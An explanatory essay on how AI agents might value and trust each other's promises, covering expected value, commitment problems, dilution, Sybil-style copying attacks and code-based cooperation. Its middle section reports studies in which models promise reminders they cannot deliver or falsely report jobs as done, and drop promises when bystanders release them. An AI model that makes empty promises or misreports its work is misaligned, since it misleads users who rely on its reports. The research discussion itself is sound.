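# Whether AI agents can make credible promises to one another whose value the recipient can estimate independently

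## What it means for one AI to trust another's promise

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents deal with one another as well as with people, and they might want things from each other that take time to deliver. Suppose one agent has 80 spare hours of processor time, and another needs them today to build a weather-forecasting service. The builder has nothing to pay with yet, so it offers a tenth of the service's profit over the coming year. The builder is the promiser, and the agent with the spare hours is the promisee, which has to decide whether to rely on the offer.

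The promisee needs to know whether the promiser will keep the promise, and what the promise is worth if it does. These come apart easily. A scrupulously honest promiser may be hopeless at forecasting the weather. Or the service may do well while the promiser runs up later debts to other agents, which come out of the income first, and then hands over an honest tenth of almost nothing. (That kind of loss, where later promises against the same resources eat into an earlier one, is dilution.)

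If the builder adds that the tenth will surely be worth 200 hours, it is making a prediction as well as a promise. In *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008), a promise differs from a prediction in that the speaker has some part in making it come true. Most promised returns include both a promise and a prediction.

The usual way to combine the two questions is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the promisee thinks the tenth is equally likely to be worth 200 hours or 50, which averages 125, and sees an 80% chance that the promise will be kept. The promise is then worth 0.8 × 125 = 100 hours, so giving up 80 hours for it looks like a decent deal.

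That multiplication is valid only if the promiser is equally likely to deliver whether it owes a little or a lot, and it is more tempted to default when it owes a lot. If the promiser would certainly deliver the 50 hours but would deliver the 200 only 60% of the time, the overall chance of delivery is still 80%, but the expected value falls to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 200 = 85 hours, which is barely enough to make the deal worthwhile.

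Economists study a simplified version of this situation called the Trust Game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a form in which one player starts with $10 and sends some of it to another, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The sender breaks even if a third of the tripled money comes back. Human receivers return 37% on average, according to the meta-analysis the paper cites, or about $1.12 for every dollar sent, so the average sender makes a small profit. The sender in a Trust Game knows what the returned money will be worth, whereas the agent with the spare processor hours has to wonder about the value of what it will get back.

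### Where the question comes from

Douglas Reay posed roughly this problem in *Believable Promises*, published on the online forum LessWrong in April 2018 as the eighth post in a series about designing safe AI. Reay imagines a group of AIs sharing a computing environment whose workings its members can inspect. When a new AI appears elsewhere and starts grabbing resources, the group sends a representative with an offer. If the newcomer joins on the group's terms and negotiates honestly, the group will later devote some resources to whatever the newcomer wants, which in Reay's example is paperclips.

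The post is about the newcomer's reasons to distrust the group, though the group also has plenty of reason to distrust the newcomer. The newcomer wasn't there when the others built the environment, so the whole setup could be a trap for naive young AIs. The program that inspects its code might leak what it finds to rivals, which could then predict its moves. Even if the group's offer is sincere, the group may strike a deal next year with another newcomer that wants fewer paperclips, or humanity may switch everything off before the rewards arrive.

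Reay doesn't ask for certainty. The newcomer has to be able to make a "fair independent estimate of the expected value of the promise", and there has to be enough evidence for that estimate to stay high after the newcomer has marked it down for whatever doubt the evidence leaves. (The post also sketches some formulas for sharing out the rewards, but holds that the structure matters less than the newcomer's ability to value it.)

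This standard is sensible but needs two clarifications. "High" has to mean higher than what the promisee gives up, or higher than its next best option. A promisee shouldn't give up 120 hours for a promise worth 100. The discount can also easily count the same doubt twice. A promisee that has already included an 80% chance that the promise will be kept in its expected value shouldn't subtract another fifth for the same uncertainty. A further discount makes sense if the promisee is risk-averse or suspects that the promiser selected the evidence.

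Because of that suspicion, the estimate has to be independent, meaning that the promisee bases it on evidence the promiser doesn't control. Reay's example is a public record of how the shared environment began. Creating it would involve filming people at several sites as they start the environment from published source code, allowing random inspections afterwards, and posting the videos and checksums (short codes that reveal any later change to a file) so widely that even a very capable AI would struggle to find and alter them all. The newcomer can treat such a record as evidence because the group couldn't easily have faked it.

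Gathering evidence takes resources, so at some point an agent stops checking, and Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, treats that stopping as the measure of trust. In Chen's escape-room game, an agent pays a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and acting on a wrong answer can be fatal. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no memory of earlier games, and 1.3 when it could remember that a particular teammate had always been right. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. But they had learned to trust the teammate's competence, since it followed a script, promised nothing, and had nothing to gain by cheating.

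### Why a sincere promise can still fail

Reay's summary of the post asks how valuable it is for an AI to be able to bind itself to "a later action that won't, at that later time, benefit it". This is the commitment problem, and the standard tool for looking at it is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version with hats in place of prison sentences. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Let a player's own cap be worth 1 to them and the other's cap 2, so that having both is worth 3 and having none is worth 0. In each cell Bill's payoff comes first:

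| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill is one point better off keeping his cap, and the same goes for Rose. Both players keeping their caps is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They get 1 point each, but would have got 2 each if neither had kept their cap.

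Trusting the other player doesn't solve this problem. Even if Bill is 90% sure that Rose will give, he expects to get 1.8 from giving and 2.8 from keeping.

Bill's belief about Rose matters a great deal if the players move in turn, as they do in the processor deal. Suppose Bill must decide today whether to hand over his cap in return for Rose's promise to send hers tomorrow. If he refuses, there is no exchange and each stays at 1. If *p* is the chance that Rose keeps her word, handing over the cap is worth 2*p* to Bill, so he should do it if *p* is above one half. But tomorrow Rose will hold both caps, and sending one will take her from 3 to 2. If she cares only about caps and nothing else depends on her choice, she won't send it. Bill can work this out today, so he puts *p* at zero and keeps his cap, and each stays at 1. This can happen even if Rose means what she says, because she can't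 do anything today to change what will suit her tomorrow.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives this inability to commit credibly as a key reason rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War, and that Russia might have prevented the war if it had been able to commit credibly to not expanding.

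The same report counts a commitment as credible when others *believe* the actor will follow through. That standard is too weak for a promisee trying to avoid being cheated, because a gullible agent can believe a promise without good reason. For the promisee's purposes, a promise is credible when the promisee has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, given what the promisee knows of the promiser's incentives, workings and situation. A commitment device can supply such a reason by visibly preventing or penalising breaking the promise. For example, Rose could leave her cap with a friend who will pass it on once Bill's arrives.

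If she just tells Bill that she'll send it, her promise is what economists call cheap talk, a message that is free to send and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such messages convey more information than cynics allow. In their example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and wants to know whether an applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. If Sally would be bored in the easy job with high ability and miserable in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, her answer is worthless, because she would give the same one whatever her ability.

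Rose's promise is worthless to Bill because she would make it whether or not she meant to keep it. Bill's trust raises her payoff from 1 to 2 if she means to send her cap, and from 1 to 3 if she means to cheat, so she has more to gain from promising when she is dishonest. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and to question each other less too, which is some comfort to Bill because Rose is a person.

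An honest Rose has no way to let Bill see what she knows about tomorrow. Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to get others to hold a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. The essay distinguishes this ability from the mechanisms agents can use to bind themselves, which it surveys at length. The stock example of such a mechanism is the driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window.

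The definition is broader than the everyday idea of commitment. An agent that accurately conveys that it will pay with 60% probability has excellent commitment ability, even though its promise is mediocre. The match is between two models, and both could be wrong about what the agent will do. Leskelä allows for such errors as long as they are small enough not to disrupt the bargaining.

A footnote describes a harder case, in which an agent conveys its intentions faithfully but leaves out something relevant about the world or about a process it started earlier. The weather-service builder might fully intend to pay its tenth, and convince the promisee of that, without mentioning that a rival service launches next week. The promisee can then be right about everything the promiser will do and still give far too much in exchange for the promise. Leskelä doubts that anyone could demand full disclosure,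 since even tiny differences in what two agents believe might matter.

### How AI agents differ from people

Bill and Rose each have one continuous life and a mind that nobody else can inspect. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that with an AI, however, one can run several copies, erase its memory or inspect its source code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) adds that copying is normal for software, so an agent may well bargain with a near-copy of itself that works for somebody else.

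Inspecting an AI's code, or running a copy to see what it does, should help the promisee, because it would provide evidence that people can't offer about themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI could also make promises that people can't, such as a credible promise to erase a secret after using it. Leskelä is less sure that inspection will reveal much. If advanced systems are trained with present-day methods, they may be about as opaque to each other as brains are. Humans at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to reading one another, and AIs from separate training runs would not, so people could turn out to be better at making credible promises.

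Copying and altering an agent also make it less clear who made a promise. If the owner of the weather service makes three copies of its agent and retrains two of them, which one owes the tenth? *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that an agent may have no unique future continuation, and may not care about the reputation of the continuations it does have. The threat of a bad reputation then does little to keep it honest. The paper also reports that current models' dispositions in this area aren't very stable, and that changing how a task is framed, or the role it suggests to the agent, can change behaviour dramatically. A promisee that has seen a model behave well in one setting should be careful about assuming it will do so in another.

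Whether an agent's promise is kept may also depend on its owner. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes, artificial agents will often act on behalf of particular humans, and those humans may have their own views about paying. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, starts from the rule that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. By that rule, a software agent can promise to ask its owner for the money but not that the owner will pay, and Reay's representative can't really promise what the rest of the group will do. The recipient of either one's promise has to estimate how parties who never spoke to it will act.

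Some of those parties can cancel a promise just by saying so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in chats with several participants and found that larger models and models using extended reasoning drop a promise when anyone directly tells them they are released, which makes the promise an odd kind of obligation. Smaller models keep promises even after the person they owed has released them. Nearly all the models comply when a bystander tells them the promise is back on. Most of those runs used a single sample with extended reasoning switched off, so the details may change.

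An AI agent can also promise something it has no way to do. For example, a chatbot may say "I will remind you tomorrow" although it won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind. With no tools and no information about when they would next run, four small open-weight models either made an impossible promise or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of their replies. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. The models made these promises to users rather than to other agents, and just over half of the requests came from hand-written templates, so the figures don't show how often the problem comes up in ordinary use.

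Tang and colleagues' results show that a promise can be empty regardless of the promiser's sincerity or incentives. They could identify an empty promise from the agent's reply and set-up, without waiting to see what happened. A promisee with access to the promiser's list of tools and its schedule could run the same check before handing anything over, but one that sees only the message cannot tell an empty promise from a sound one.

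## Working out what a promise is worth without taking the promiser's word

The processor deal had only two possible payouts, but most promises can turn out in more ways than that. A promisee can extend the same calculation to any number of scenarios:

value = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario) × (chance the promiser keeps the promise in it) × (what the promisee then receives)

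The promisee has to measure what it receives in its own terms. An agent that wants paperclips and gets steel wire should count the paperclips it can make from the wire.

Suppose a group of AI agents promises a newcomer 100 units of some resource next year in exchange for help today. The newcomer's estimates might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability | Chance the group pays | Units received if it pays | Adds to the value |
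|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the group can pay in full | 0.6 | 0.9 | 100 | 54 |
| B: later deals have cut the newcomer's share | 0.25 | 0.8 | 25 | 5 |
| C: humans have shut the group down | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The promise is worth 59 units. A newcomer that took the group at its word would value it at 100 units and might give up 80 for it.

Multiplying the average chance of payment by the average payment gives the wrong value when the two are correlated. In the table, the averages are 74% and about 66 units, which gives 49 units. That is ten too few, because the group is most likely to pay in the scenario where it pays most. In the processor deal, the same shortcut gave too high a value, because the builder was more likely to default on a large debt. Bankers worry about this second pattern, which the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) calls specific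 wrong-way risk. It arises when the nature of a deal makes the amount at stake with a particular counterparty rise with that counterparty's chance of default.

Banks use a formula similar to the one above to estimate the loss they expect on a loan. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines this expected loss as the probability that the borrower defaults, times the amount outstanding at that point, times the fraction the bank won't recover. The committee, which writes international banking standards, warns that a long-run average of the unrecovered fraction can be too low for a recession, when the assets a borrower has pledged may have lost value. A promisee that hopes to seize the promiser's processors after a default should likewise estimate their value at the time of the default, since other agents may be failing and selling their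 processors at the same time.

The newcomer is unlikely to know the chances of payment as exactly as the table gives them. Suppose it can only put the chance between 0.7 and 0.95 in scenario A, and between 0.5 and 0.9 in scenario B. The promise is then worth between about 45 and 63 units. A cautious newcomer should accept only if its side of the deal costs less than 45. If its side costs 50, it might pay for more evidence before deciding. It should look mainly for evidence about scenario A, because uncertainty about that scenario accounts for 15 of the 17.5 units between the top and bottom of the range.

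Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the probabilities of the scenarios as known. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.25 instead of 0.15, and scenario A is less likely by the same amount, the bottom of the range drops from 45 to 38. The newcomer may also have missed some scenarios. A crude remedy is to set aside some probability for them and assume the promise is worth nothing in them. Setting aside 5% would lower the original estimate from 59 to 56.

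### Evidence from outside the promiser

The newcomer can estimate each scenario's probability by looking at how similar groups have fared, or by asking a forecaster with no stake in the deal, which may be an AI. A published plan for how humans mean to end the whole arrangement would help it assess scenario C. Reay notes that such a plan would also benefit the group, because newcomers would discount its promises less and it could win them over with smaller ones.

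The promise is harder to value in Scenario B because the group itself decides whether to make later deals. Forecasting those deals means predicting the group's choices, and the group could change its mind after the newcomer has helped. The newcomer may do better to ask the group to limit later deals in a way the newcomer can check.

The chance that the group pays depends on what it will have to give up at the time to do so, what it would lose by defaulting, and how its code makes decisions. Records of how it treated earlier promisees are useful if keeping those promises meant giving up something significant. The newcomer could also look for someone who will lose money if the group defaults, and find out what they charge for taking that risk.

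In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard to protect customers who hire AI agents. The customer's fee stays in escrow until someone has checked the work. Some jobs, such as currency trading, require the agent to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For those, an underwriter can agree to reimburse the customer if the job fails in specified ways. The underwriter estimates how likely a failure is and how much it would cost, charges a premium, and may require the agent to post collateral.

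A promisee can learn something about how likely an agent is to fail from the premium an underwriter charges, even without seeing the underwriter's calculations. An underwriter that charges 10 units to cover a loss of 100, and expects to make money, presumably thinks failure is less than 10% likely. But the promisee needs to know about any collateral before drawing that conclusion. If the underwriter can seize 50 units from the agent after a failure, it stands to lose only the other 50, so it could expect to make money on the same premium even if the chance of failure were almost 20%.

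Hua and colleagues leave the pricing to each underwriter because the risks differ so much between jobs. Their standard therefore gives the promisee somebody with money at stake to consult, but no method for estimating what the promise is worth. The underwriter's price also has to be independent of the promiser, so an underwriter that the promiser owns is no help. Neither is one that couldn't afford to pay a claim, because the promisee would then have to estimate the value of the underwriter's promise as well.

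The promisee must still estimate how much it will receive. In Reay's example, the group promises to devote X resources to making paperclips, and expects this to produce Y extra "time-weighted paperclip years". The group can commit to X, but Y is a prediction, so the newcomer should make its own estimate of Y from what it knows about wire and factories.

The two sides also need to mean the same thing by "paperclip". Burgess points out that independent agents have their own internal languages, so a shared word may mean something different to each of them. In his notation, when an offer and an acceptance only partly match, the recipient gets only the overlap. If a newcomer wants steel paperclips and accepts a promise of "paperclips" from a group that means any kind, it should count only the steel ones it expects to get.

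Burgess holds the receiver responsible if a provider fails it, because the receiver could have arranged other providers or planned for the failure. This is rather harsh on a receiver with only one possible provider, and he accepts that an agent with no choice but to rely on a promise has given up its independence. But using several promisers is good advice for an agent that can. Five promises of 20 units, each as reliable as one promise of 100, have the same expected value, and the receiver is much less likely to end up with nothing, unless the same cause would make all five promisers fail.

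### Later deals

Scenario B reduces the value of the newcomer's promise a lot, even though the group usually keeps its word in that scenario. If the newcomer could rule out later deals and move scenario B's whole 0.25 to scenario A, the promise would be worth 76.5 units instead of 59.

Promisers can cause this kind of dilution by mistake. Burgess gives the example of an agent that promises 10 parking spaces to 20 cars, and notes that the drivers might solve the problem by taking turns. That works because parking spaces can be reused, but an agent that promised the same 100 hours of processor time to two customers can't keep both promises, even if one customer is willing to wait.

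Reay describes a worse case, in which the group has promised X to Clippy, the newcomer in his paperclip example, and later meets Dippy, which wants as few paperclips as possible. If the group takes Dippy's share out of Clippy's, Clippy suffers ordinary dilution. But if the group finds another X for Dippy, and unmaking a paperclip takes as many resources as making one, the group keeps both promises in full and Clippy ends up with nothing. If Clippy thinks there is a one in four chance of this, it should value the promise a quarter lower, even if it is certain that the group is honest.

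Later deals can also benefit earlier promisees. Reay compares a deal between AIs to a merger, in which shareholders accept a smaller share of a much larger company. Suppose five agents have equal claims on 500 units, so each expects 100. If a sixth joins with an equal claim and brings 120 units, the six split 620 units and each expects about 103. Whether a promisee should object to a newcomer therefore depends on whether the newcomer will bring more than it takes.

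Investors who buy government bonds have the same worry as Clippy. A government that sells long-term bonds today can't stop its successors from borrowing more, and the extra borrowing makes default more likely, which lowers the value of the existing bonds. *Debt Dilution and Sovereign Default Risk* (Hatchondo, Martinez and Sosa-Padilla, 2016) explains that rational investors expect this and pay less for the bonds, so the government loses money today because it can't limit what its successors do. An AI group that can't limit its later deals would similarly have to offer newcomers more, so it has a selfish reason to look for a way to bind itself.

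In one model of government debt, fitted to Spanish data, the government defaults 2.8 times per century. Defaults fall to 0.6 per century if, whenever the government borrows, it must compensate existing bondholders for the amount that the new borrowing lowers the price of their bonds. But applying this rule requires knowing what the bonds would have sold for without the new borrowing, which nobody can observe. Clippy would have the same difficulty proving how many paperclips it would have got if the group had never met Dippy.

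Hatchondo and colleagues find that simpler rules achieve most of the gain. One penalises the government when its debt passes a threshold, and another when it sells bonds at too low a price. An AI group could adopt a version of the first rule by promising to pay a penalty if its total commitments ever exceed some fraction of its resources. Clippy could check this if it could see a complete list of the group's commitments, but a secret deal would defeat the rule.

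Clippy could also ask the group to fulfill its promise to Clippy before its promises to anyone who joins later. Companies often rank their creditors this way, but this protects creditors only partly, because new borrowing can still make the company more likely to default on everyone. Ranking also doesn't stop Dippy from waiting until the group has made Clippy's paperclips and then having them destroyed. To prevent that, Clippy needs a promise about how many paperclips exist, or a promise that the group won't fund their destruction.

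Another defence is to ask for payment sooner, which leaves the promiser less time to make later deals. Governments would then borrow for short periods and have to borrow again, possibly after interest rates have risen. For AI agents, earlier payment could rule out the deals that promises are meant to make possible, in which the promiser cannot pay until later.

### Splitting a fixed pool

Reay suggests promising a share that depends on N, the number of newcomers the group makes deals with before it becomes so strong that it no longer needs to make any. If the group predicts that N will be 5, it can set aside a pool of 5X and promise each newcomer 5X/N. If N does turn out to be 5, each newcomer gets X.

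This has the advantage that the group can't promise more than it has put in the pool. But the prediction that N will be 5 isn't enough to work out what a share is worth. Suppose N is equally likely to be 1 or 9, which still averages 5. A newcomer that is alone gets the whole 5X, and one of nine gets about 0.56X. The average is about 2.8X. (Dividing by an uncertain number tends to have this effect, because the cases with few claimants raise the share by more than the cases with many claimants lower it.)

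That average is right only for the first newcomer, which will be there whether N is 1 or 9. A newcomer that joins second can see that N isn't 1, so it must be 9, and the share is worth 0.56X. The first newcomer's share is worth more on average because it has a good chance of having the pool to itself, but the group never gives out more than 5X in total.

If the first newcomer had to give up X to join, it would get back 2.8X on average, but half the time it would lose almost half of what it put in. A risk-averse newcomer might prefer a fixed X. The group has a lot of control over N because it chooses whom to deal with, so it could guarantee that N will never exceed 10, which would make every share at least X/2.

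The pool also gives every newcomer an incentive to add copies of itself. If there are five promisees, each expecting X, and one adds five copies, the pool is split into ten claims worth X/2 each. The copier holds six claims and collects 3X, while the other four promisees get X/2 each. Even one extra copy would have raised the copier's share from X to about 1.67X. This is a Sybil attack, in which one agent gains by posing as several. Reay calls it a "Beggars-in-Spain attack".

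Reay considers two ways the attack might happen. The group itself might create fake newcomers to shrink the shares of the real ones. To prevent this, he would have inspection programs scan the group's members, and a real newcomer would want evidence that the scans happened. An outsider might also send in many versions of itself, so Reay proposes that newcomers with nearly identical goals shouldn't earn in proportion to their number.

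That second remedy is too weak. If the rule counts a set of near-identical agents as the square root of their number, the copier's six agents count as about 2.45 claims. They collect about 1.9X, which is less than 3X but still nearly twice an honest share. To remove the gain completely, the group would have to give the whole set a single share. This would be unfair to two independent AIs that both happen to like paperclips. A copier could also get around it by having one copy ask for staples and trade them for paperclips later.

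### Paying for what each newcomer adds

Reay's alternative is to scale the reward to what each newcomer contributes, which might be processors, or new algorithms and data that help the group use the processors it already has. The reward then no longer depends on N. As long as the group promises each newcomer less than that newcomer adds, later deals needn't use up what the group owes to earlier promisees.

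Bitcoin is a well-studied precedent for paying for processors in this way. Its network pays computers for solving puzzles by trial and error, and a participant's average reward is proportional to its share of all the guesses. Splitting a computer's work between ten accounts therefore doesn't change its owner's expected reward. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) calls a reward rule Sybil-proof if a participant that divides its computing power among several accounts can never get more in total than it would with one.

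Dividing a network's reward in proportion to computing power is provably the only rule that meets five conditions when participants care only about their average reward. It never charges participants, pays out the whole reward, ignores participants' names, is Sybil-proof (no one gains by splitting into several accounts), and satisfies a weak condition against gaining by merging. Suppose instead that the network pays according to the square root of computing power, and two participants have 4 units each. Each gets half the reward, but if one of them splits into four accounts with 1 unit each, it gets two thirds. Paying according to the square would remove the incentive to split but reward participants for merging.

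Participants in the network don't have to trust one another's claims about how much computing they did, because puzzle solutions take a lot of computing to find but little to check. Chen and colleagues describe how a network could collect many solutions to easier puzzles and use them to estimate each participant's computing power quite accurately. A group of AIs could test a newcomer's processors in much the same way, and the newcomer could check the group's calculations.

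Algorithms and data are much harder to reward, because what they add depends on what the group already has. A clever scheduling method is worth little to a group that received a similar one last week. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies contributions of this kind, whose value shrinks as more participants join. A standard way to divide the proceeds is the Shapley value, which gives each participant the average of what it would add on joining, taken over all possible orders in which the participants could join.

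In their example, one of three participants adds 3 if it arrives first, 2 on average if it arrives second, and 1 if it arrives last, so its Shapley value is 2. If it enters an identical copy, the two together receive 7/3. The copy adds nothing to the group's output, but whichever of the two arrives first gets the credit, and that first arrival tends to be earlier than a single participant's would be, when a contribution counts for more. More copies would push the total towards 3, the amount the participant would add if nobody else had contributed. A participant therefore gains by copying itself here too, though less than with the fixed pool, where it can take almost everything by making enough copies.

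Han and colleagues show that other rules stop this. The Banzhaf value averages what a participant adds over every possible combination of the others, counting each combination equally. The participant in the example gets 2 with or without one copy, and its total falls to 1.5 with two copies. But payments under this rule needn't add up to the amount available. Another rule pays each participant what the group would lose if it left, so a participant and its copy both get nothing, because the group loses nothing if only one of them leaves. However, two honest newcomers that had independently discovered the same algorithm would also get nothing, and a spiteful rival that obtained a newcomer's algorithm could wipe out the newcomer's reward by contributing it again.

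All of these rules require someone to judge how productive the group would be with different sets of contributors. The group will usually know this best, but it also owes the reward. If it can decide later that the newcomer's algorithm wasn't very useful, the newcomer still has to rely on the group's word. They could instead agree beforehand on a public set of test problems and a formula that turns the improvement into a reward. The newcomer could then run the tests itself and know what it was owed before handing over the algorithm, although it would have to show the group the result without revealing the algorithm.

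### When the two sides disagree about the future

If a promiser and a promisee put different probabilities into the formula, they will get different values. This can make it easier for them to find a deal they both like.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They could have the robot cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them, or give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects the second option to be worth 27, a 90% chance of 30, so they both prefer it.

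The robot can't produce this result with fixed weights on its owners' wishes. If the weights are fairly equal, it will always cut the cake in half, and if they are unequal enough, it will always favour the same person. Critch proves that a machine serving people with different beliefs must change the weights as it learns, or some possible gain will go unused. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. After three such observations it would be 729 to 1, and Bob's wishes would count for almost nothing, even though he was happy to agree to the arrangement.

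Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present the same result as a way of settling bets, and suggest that it matters for contracts and treaties as well as robots. The builder of the weather service could use it. Suppose the builder is 90% sure that the service will succeed, while the agent with the spare processor hours puts the chance at 50%. If the builder promises to provide 100 hours if the service *fails*, it expects to give up only 10 hours on average, but the promisee would estimate the promise to be worth up to 50.

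But a builder whose service has failed probably can't pay. If the promisee thinks there is only a 20% chance of payment after a failure, the promise is worth 10 hours to it and the advantage is gone. Putting 100 hours in escrow at the start would solve this, but the builder is only making promises because it doesn't have 100 hours.

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob still disagree after taking each other's beliefs into account, and he calls this assumption critical. It often won't hold for a promise. If the builder eagerly offers to pay in case of failure, the promisee should consider why. The builder might have seen excellent test results, in which case the promisee's 50% estimate of success is too low and the promise is worth less than 50. Or it might never intend to pay. Critch suggests that the two sides could trade information as well as promises, but he leaves the method for later work.

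He also warns that people might misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, to get better terms. Meeting his condition for leaving no gains unused doesn't guarantee that a deal is worth signing. A machine that gives Alice everything and Bob nothing also meets it, because any change in Bob's favour would leave Alice worse off. Bob still has to compare what he expects to get from the deal with what he could get elsewhere.

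### Deals that have to come early

Alice and Bob have to make their deal before the robot sees the cake, because once they know it's red, Alice has no reason to offer Bob anything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals that are possible only before the outcome is known, and its cases don't require the parties to disagree about the odds. Insurance is a familiar example, since a homeowner can buy it only before lightning strikes the house.

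Forethought's main example involves the United States and China just before a period of extremely fast AI progress. Suppose each has a 50% chance of getting so far ahead that it ends up with 10,000 units of resources and leaves the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Since 10,000 is four tenfold increases above 1, an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or 1 is as good as two tenfold increases for certain, or 100 units. Each country should therefore greatly prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

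At even odds, each country would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to about 6,000, and at 99% it is below 900. Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, even though the odds might move back towards even. If one country's chance is 90% and tomorrow's news is equally likely to change it to 81% or 99%, the surplus will be about 8,260 or 880, which averages 4,570, compared with about 6,000 today.

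In this example, the two countries can be very unsure who would win and still be right to sign early, when their estimates may be at their worst. Both would accept an even split if the chance of an American victory were anywhere between about 8% and 92%. The chance that the other side keeps the deal matters more. If a cheated country ends up with 1 unit, and the odds of winning without a deal are even, it should sign only if it thinks the other side is at least 54% likely to keep its word.

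The gain depends heavily on what the countries are assumed to want. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the ten-thousandth unit of resources as much as the first, would find a guaranteed 5,000 units very slightly worse than an even chance of 10,000 or 1. Two such AIs that agree about the odds have no reason to share the risk.

An AI that doesn't mind risk could sell insurance to somebody more cautious. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie doesn't mind risk and Bob does, and each will have 100 units if the economy does well or 10 if it does badly. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in good times and she will give him 8 in bad times. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he now has 18 units in bad times instead of 10, and the arrangement is as good to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 before.

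Agents can also make early deals because they value the same resources differently in different scenarios. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources will do 100 times as much moral good as usual, and Ben doesn't care about this. Each will have 50 units in either case. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if that happens, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's average rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and Ava's expected moral good nearly doubles by her estimate. A promise with only a 10% chance of delivering anything can therefore be worth a lot to a promisee who values resources highly in that scenario, which is another reason for promisees to estimate a promise's value themselves.

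These deals are hard to secure because they often involve wealth that doesn't exist yet and so can't be put in escrow. Forethought also worries that people will sign away future resources before they understand what those resources are worth. When the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most of them sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources anyone can commit, perhaps to a tenth. It also suggests letting the parties agree that a later AI model can cancel the deal if it finds that the terms were badly conceived. Each side would then have to account for the chance of cancellation when estimating what the other's promise is worth.

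## Trust by reading, proving or simulating the other agent's code

Bill had no reason to rely on Rose's promise to send her cap, because tomorrow she would be better off keeping it. If Rose were an AI agent, she could hand tomorrow's decision to a short program that sends her cap as soon as Bill's arrives, and let him read it. As long as she can't swap the program overnight, Bill can tell from the code that she will send her cap once his arrives, even if she would then be better off keeping it.

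That works because Bill moves first and Rose's program only has to react. Two agents that must act at the same time have a harder problem, because each wants its choice to depend on the other's. Game theorists study this problem by imagining that Bill and Rose each write a program to play for them. Each program receives the full text of the other, then either gives away its author's cap or keeps it. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither author could do better by changing only their own program.

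Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004 and described a very simple program that gives if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise keeps. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists three earlier works that describe the same program, the first from 1984. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

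If Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs give, and each player gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's CliqueBot keeps her cap, and he gets at most 1. The same goes for Rose, so neither has a reason to switch.

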